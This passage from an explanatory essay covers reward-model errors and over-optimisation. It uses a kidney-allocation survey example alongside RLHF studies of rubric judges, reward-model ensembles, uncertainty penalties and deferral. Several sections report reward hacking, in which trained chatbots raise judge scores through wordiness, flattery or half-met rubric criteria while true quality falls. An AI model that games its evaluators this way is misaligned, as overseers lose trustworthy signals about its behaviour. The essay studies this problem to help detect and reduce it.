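To produce this fall, the error has to grow as the chatbot changes. Independent normal errors can't produce it, as the selection example shows. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts the curve by a constant, so a judge that overrates every answer equally can't produce it either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus noise plus a bias towards features such as wordiness and flattery. Reward hacking begins when training raises the average bias instead of the true reward. Suppose, for example, that extra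 words make answers better up to 300 words and worse after that. If a reward model is fitted to shorter answers, its data don't include the turning point, just as the kidney survey had no patients with more than 25 years to gain. Its score may keep rising with length, in which case training will make the answers too long.

Some methods train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how well their answers do when judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

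A larger version of the gold-model experiment shows how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted Qwen3 reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, and for each of 128 new prompts searched through up to 8,192 answers. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

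√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many normally distributed values with the help of noisy comparisons, much like the selection example.

If this is right, more comparisons would bring rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 would raise the limit by only 41%, and doubling it would take a trillion comparisons. Developers should also let K grow only about as fast as ln M, because raising K faster would add risk without adding gain. The measured peaks fitted the square root of ln M very well and clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest reward model, however, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost equally well, and in that case going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 would double the gain.

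Developers now often replace the fitted reward model with a language model that checks answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on questions about medicine and science. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, and in others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed much more closely with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and measured the share that the whole panel rejected:

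| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credits rejected, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | still rising at the end, to 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of all cases, a criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for one.

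Some over-optimisation remained even with the strong judge, because the rubric left things out. Judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared the answers without it. Training had made answers more complete by the rubric's criteria, but also less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs with current methods. A better judge can greatly reduce it, and the remaining failures then depend more on what the criteria omit. These runs used models with up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems, so they don't show how severe the problem is in those systems.

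Developers can also collect new feedback during training and update the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), reward models that learned only an expert model's numerical scores became over-optimised within 200 training steps of each update. Reward models that also learned the expert's written feedback were considerably more robust. Like the robot experiments, this result suggests that reasons contain information missing from a numerical score.

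### What large pretrained models add

Someone who works with reward models could object that comparisons with the kidney model are unfair. A large language model is trained on text about boxes, medicine and good manners before it is trained on any preference data, so it should need less help to learn that size matters and background colour doesn't.

Good evidence shows that this knowledge helps. In Le and colleagues' tests, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters usually transferred better than the one with 1 billion. After training on HelpSteer3, the larger model ranked 61% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly and the smaller one 53%. Their penalty on changed representations also worked, which suggests that fine-tuning can damage useful knowledge. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge made far fewer mistakes than the weaker one. Gao and colleagues found that the constants in their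 formulas changed smoothly with the reward model's size.

But world knowledge did not make transfer reliable. For the Qwen models, the same move from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic's data gave 58% for the larger model and 59% for the smaller. A model also can't infer from world knowledge which group of annotators it will encounter next. And it may encode that two sentences mean the same thing but still score them differently, as the rewording experiments suggest. Dragan's point about knowing what people want without acting on it also applies to scoring.

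A better reward model reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation of the errors in the selection example falls from 1 to 0.5, the best of 1,000 answers has an average score of 3.6 and a true value of 2.9, so 80% of the apparent gain is real, up from 50%. This improvement depends on the errors staying small for every kind of answer that the search can reach, and average accuracy on familiar answers doesn't show that they will.

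### What carries over to a model with two weights

The kidney model avoids some of these failures. Rewording a patient's record doesn't change the score as long as the years and dependents stay the same. If every patient with many years to gain also has no dependents, the researcher can see this in a table before fitting the model. But nobody can list all the features of a text that might accompany a preferred answer.

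Features left out of the model can still bias its weights. If the patients with more years to gain were also younger, and respondents cared about age, the weight on years would include part of the effect of age. That weight would then be wrong for a hospital where a new treatment gave older patients as many extra years as younger ones.

Whether the selection effect applies depends on where the error comes from. Suppose the model leaves out how reliably patients take their medicine, and this is unrelated to their years and dependents. High-scoring patients are then no less reliable than others, and if the rest of the model is right, the winner's score is not inflated on average. But if doctors' estimates of the years gained contain errors, the patient with the highest estimate will often be someone whose doctor was too optimistic, as in the example with 1,000 answers. A typing error that turns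 1 dependent into 12 corresponds to a heavy-tailed error.

Mistakes in the weights do less damage in a small model, at least inside the fitted range, because every patient's score contains the same two mistakes. The regret from choosing the patient with the highest score is at most

error in weight per year × range of years + error in weight per dependent × range of dependents

If the weights are off by 0.02 and 0.05, and patients range from 5 to 20 years and from 0 to 4 dependents, the regret is at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, however many patients the hospital searches through. A neural network has no comparably simple limit. The kidney model's limit holds only if utility is linear in the two features and the records are correct, and it rises as the range of years widens.

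A model with few weights can fit the data well and still lead to poor choices. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are weighted sums of features, like the kidney model's utility. With enough comparisons, maximum likelihood finds the right weights, but a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward can still fail when the data cover some options poorly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed that a more pessimistic estimate can succeed if the data cover the relevant options well enough. So although the hospital has only two weights to estimate, it could choose poorly from a list of unusual patients even after 10,000 answers about typical ones.

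## Using a model that passes only some of the tests

A model that can't be trusted on unusual patients may still work well for ordinary ones. The hospital has to work out which cases it can rely on the model for, then decide how to handle the rest.

### Reporting a range instead of one answer

The researcher can keep every model that fits nearly as well as the best one, use each to answer the same question, and report the range of results. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all the models whose error on test data is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's. If the reference model mispredicts 27% of answers and ε is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model that mispredicts at most 28%. The researcher has to choose ε, and a very small value could exclude the right model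 by chance, because an error rate measured on 200 answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

Economists use a related method, partial identification, to find which answers would remain possible even with unlimited data of the same kind. They trace it to Charles Manski. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to menus that nobody has been offered yet. The identified set contains every value of the unknown choice probability that is compatible with the known probabilities.

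For example, suppose 60% of respondents choose patient A over B, 70% choose A over C, and 61% choose B over C. A logit model fits these shares almost exactly and predicts that 48% would choose A from a menu of all three. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes Manski's approach, which leaves utility unspecified and works with people's rankings. Under this approach, the share choosing A could be anything from 30% to 60%. It can't exceed 60% because anyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B, and it can't be below 30% because at most 70% of people (40% + 30%) prefer B or C to A.

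In the earlier choice between a patient who would gain 60 years and one who would gain 25 and has two dependents, the linear formula gives the 60-year patient a 0.95 probability of being chosen, and the flat formula gives 0.35. This range includes 0.5, so the survey doesn't show which patient most people would choose, and averaging the two predictions to get 0.65 would hide that uncertainty.

The width of the range depends on what the researcher is willing to assume about the years after the 25th:

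| Assumption | Possible share choosing the 60-year patient |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 |
| Later years never count against a patient | 0.35 to 1 |
| They also never count for more than earlier years | 0.35 to 0.95 |
| They also count for at least a fifth as much as earlier years | 0.52 to 0.95 |

The last assumption is enough to predict the majority, though not its size. The break-even point is about 17% of an earlier year's weight, so the hospital only needs to know whether a later year's weight is above that.

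The flat formula is a realistic alternative. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, and 10 of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules for some features.

Rival models can make similar predictions within the fitted range. Suppose one patient would gain 24 years and has no dependents, and another would gain 10 years and has one. Both formulas predict that 75% of people will choose the first patient. If the other well-fitting models have weights between 0.09 and 0.11 per year and between 0.25 and 0.35 per dependent, their predictions range from 71% to 78%. The hospital can safely predict that a majority will choose the first patient, as long as the people and circumstances are like those in the survey.

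A range can also be too wide to help. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that judging each policy by its worst case over the identified set can be very conservative and may produce no recommendation. That is the correct result for the 60-year patient, but the hospital still has to decide who gets the kidney.

### Why a group of models can agree and be wrong

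How far a range of predictions can be trusted depends on which rival models it includes. Suppose the researcher resamples the survey 100 times and fits the linear formula to each sample, getting weights that vary as in the last example. For the 60-year patient, the predictions run from 0.92 to 0.97. All 100 models assume that later years count in full, so the narrow range is not evidence that this assumption is true.

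Larger models have the same problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models in each set of 25 had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

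Averaging five such models helped. With the largest models, summaries chosen by the average beat the original system's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those chosen by a single model. But the five models also shared mistakes. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and a system trained against the group gave lists roughly half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within a group measures uncertainty well for close calls, but understates it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

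Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared error limits the benefit. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 models is only about as good as averaging two independent ones. The models' scores also can't reveal the error they share. If every model overrates long-lived patients by 1 point, the scores are the same as if those patients deserved 1 point more and the models were right. Only an outside check, such as new human judgements, can distinguish the two cases.

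Combining several evaluators doesn't reliably prevent over-optimisation either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems against a group of evaluators improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, as with a single evaluator. A useful set of rival models therefore needs to include different assumptions, such as a cutoff on years or a threshold for dependents.

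### Asking where the rivals disagree

The best remedy is usually to collect the missing answers. If the only candidates are the linear and flat formulas, the researcher can ask ten randomly chosen people about the 60-year patient and accept the linear formula if at least eight choose that patient. This procedure picks the wrong formula about 1% of the time or less. Identifying a formula between the two would take more answers, preferably about patients with 30, 40 and 50 years to gain.

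Active learning automates this by using a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two such methods with random questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 questions each. With stable linear preferences, active questioning learned faster. The results were mixed when the researchers broke the assumptions behind it:

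| Problem | When active questioning still helped | When it lost its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change partway through | Five features, with the Bayesian method | Ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions |
| The model has the wrong form | A few interactions between features | If–then rules with few features, or many features missing from the model |
| Answers are noisy | Random error in comparing utilities, with the Bayesian method | Weights that vary from one question to the next |

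In some cases with ten features, active questioning did worse than random questioning. It had chosen its questions to learn the person's old preferences, and new answers then had to outweigh the old ones. When the model has the wrong form, the method chooses questions that would be informative if the form were right. A person who ignores the exact number of dependents may therefore get many questions designed to measure a weight per dependent.

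These are simulations, so they don't show how often each problem occurs. Real kidney decisions seem to have all three problems to some degree, since people's answers vary from day to day and many people use thresholds. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight and letting the model include interactions or if–then rules. It also makes sense to choose some questions at random, because they can reveal a pattern that none of the rival models contains. For language reward models, Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing questions that a group of models disagreed on did no better than choosing them at random.

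### Leaving some cases to people

If nobody can collect new answers in time, the hospital can use the model only for patients like those in the survey. It has to check combinations of features as well as each feature separately, because a survey might include patients with 25 years to gain and patients with four dependents, but nobody with both. Under this restriction, the model can't help with unfamiliar patients, who may be the ones the hospital most wanted it for.

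The hospital can't use the model's own confidence to find these patients. The linear formula gives the 60-year patient 95%, so a rule that sends only close calls to a committee would miss this case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in models that analyse images of the Earth. Confidence was related to accuracy on clean images, but as the researchers corrupted the images more severely, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of predictions fell to zero. For the most overconfident models, withholding those predictions did harm.

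Better measures of uncertainty can help choose which cases to defer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied which of a language model's judgements to send to a stronger judge. Sending the cases with the closest scores achieved 5% of the best possible gain. Asking the model for 95% intervals and sending the cases with the widest ones achieved 26%. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a model trained to estimate its own uncertainty chose cases better than random selection did. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that uncertainty estimates worked better on corrupted images than methods trained directly to decide when to defer.

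For the kidney model, the natural rule is to refer a case when the rivals predict different majorities. If every rival predicts between 49% and 51%, though, the public is evenly divided, and more research on the model won't change that.

Handing over a case also affects the person who receives it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment to more patients than they did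 without AI. The test also favored the AI, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that deferral sends people through one of two processes, depending on how uncertain the model is about their case. If uncertainty is concentrated in an under-represented group, deferral can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. In the hospital, children might always go to the committee while most adults get the model's recommendation. The committee's decisions also reflect its members' values, which may differ from those of the people who took the public survey. Even so, 17 of the 20 people in the kidney interviews wanted any use of AI to be cautious and under substantial human oversight.

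### Penalising uncertain options

Developers who optimise against a reward model can't refer every answer to a person, so they often lower the scores of answers on which several reward models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of doing this are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

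A large β gives the ordinary average of the models' scores, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

The linear and flat formulas score the 60-year patient at 6.0 and 2.5. Both give the other patient 3.1, so caution doesn't change that patient's score:

| Rule | Score of the 60-year patient | Patient chosen |
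|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.25 | 60-year patient |
| Cautious score, β = 2 | 3.57 | 60-year patient |
| Cautious score, β = 0.5 | 2.85 | 25-year patient |
| Lowest score | 2.50 | 25-year patient |

The amount of caution therefore decides who gets the kidney, and the hospital can't tell from the survey how much is right. The kind of caution matters too. If the hospital wants to limit how much it could lose by choosing wrongly, it should pick the 60-year patient. That choice loses 0.6 if the flat formula is right, while the other loses 2.9 if the linear formula is right. The variance version can also be too cautious. With β = 0.5, it gives the 60-year patient a score of 1.19, which is lower than the score from either formula.

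Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty is only as good as the estimate of uncertainty. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide one. With five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. If all the models make the same mistake, their scores agree and the penalty is close to zero.

Caution is easier to justify for a chatbot than for a hospital, because a chatbot that avoids an uncertain answer can usually give a familiar one with little loss. A hospital that always penalises uncertainty when choosing between patients would disadvantage those with unusual records, even when most people would have chosen them.

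### Adapting from a few new examples

Two methods from 2026 try to make an existing model work in new situations without refitting it. The first, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), keeps the reward function and changes how the system describes new options. For example, a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class might encounter modelling clay. A language model compares the behaviour people preferred with behaviour they didn't, and infers an intention, such as packing art supplies. It then matches each new object to a familiar one that serves the same purpose, so the robot treats the clay as a paintbrush and applies the old reward.

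Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. Known reward functions determined which of two behaviours counted as preferred, and GIFT predicted this better than methods that matched objects by appearance or name, or that used a language model without the inferred intention. The improvement over the next-best method was 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. GIFT also worked on a physical robot arm. It doesn't estimate its own confidence or abstain when that confidence is low.

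For the kidney model, the matching step would contain the disputed assumption. If the system matched the patient who would gain 60 years with the most similar patient in the survey, who would gain 25, it would give the same answer as the flat formula. GIFT is more useful when people broadly agree on what the new option is for.

The second method adapts to new people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* gives a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, a few of a person's choices and asks it to predict the next one. The researchers proved that a simplified transformer can keep making errors about new people even after seeing unlimited choices. They then added response times, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The table shows how often GPT-2, a small language model, predicted the choices of new kinds of people correctly:

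| Data | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, 4 examples | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Real food choices, 16 examples | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The paper describes adapting from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only the simplified transformer. If a new person follows the logit formula with known features, an ordinary logit fit will find the right weights given enough varied choices. With the food choices, response times helped more when the network was given 16 examples than when it was given 4, so they don't seem to make up for having very few choices. For a new committee member, the hospital could easily record response times in an online questionnaire, though a slow answer might reflect an interruption instead of a difficult decision. The food data came from only 42 people, so it is still unclear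 how much response times would help with moral choices.

### Matching the checks to the use

A model can be good enough for one use and not for another. Each row of the table adds to the checks in the row above:

| Use | Checks it requires | Failure that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices | Held-out fit, error on similar new domains, and tests of any menu or circumstance that will change | Rival models that fit equally well disagree about the forecast that matters |
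| Advise people | Repeated questions, answers after correcting mistaken beliefs, and a chance to reject the rule itself | People reject the recommendation once they are informed |
| Optimise | New human judgements of the highest-scoring options, repeated as the search continues | Scores keep rising while the new judgements stop improving |

A company that only wants to find its best-selling design can skip the middle row, and its new judgements in the last row would be actual sales.
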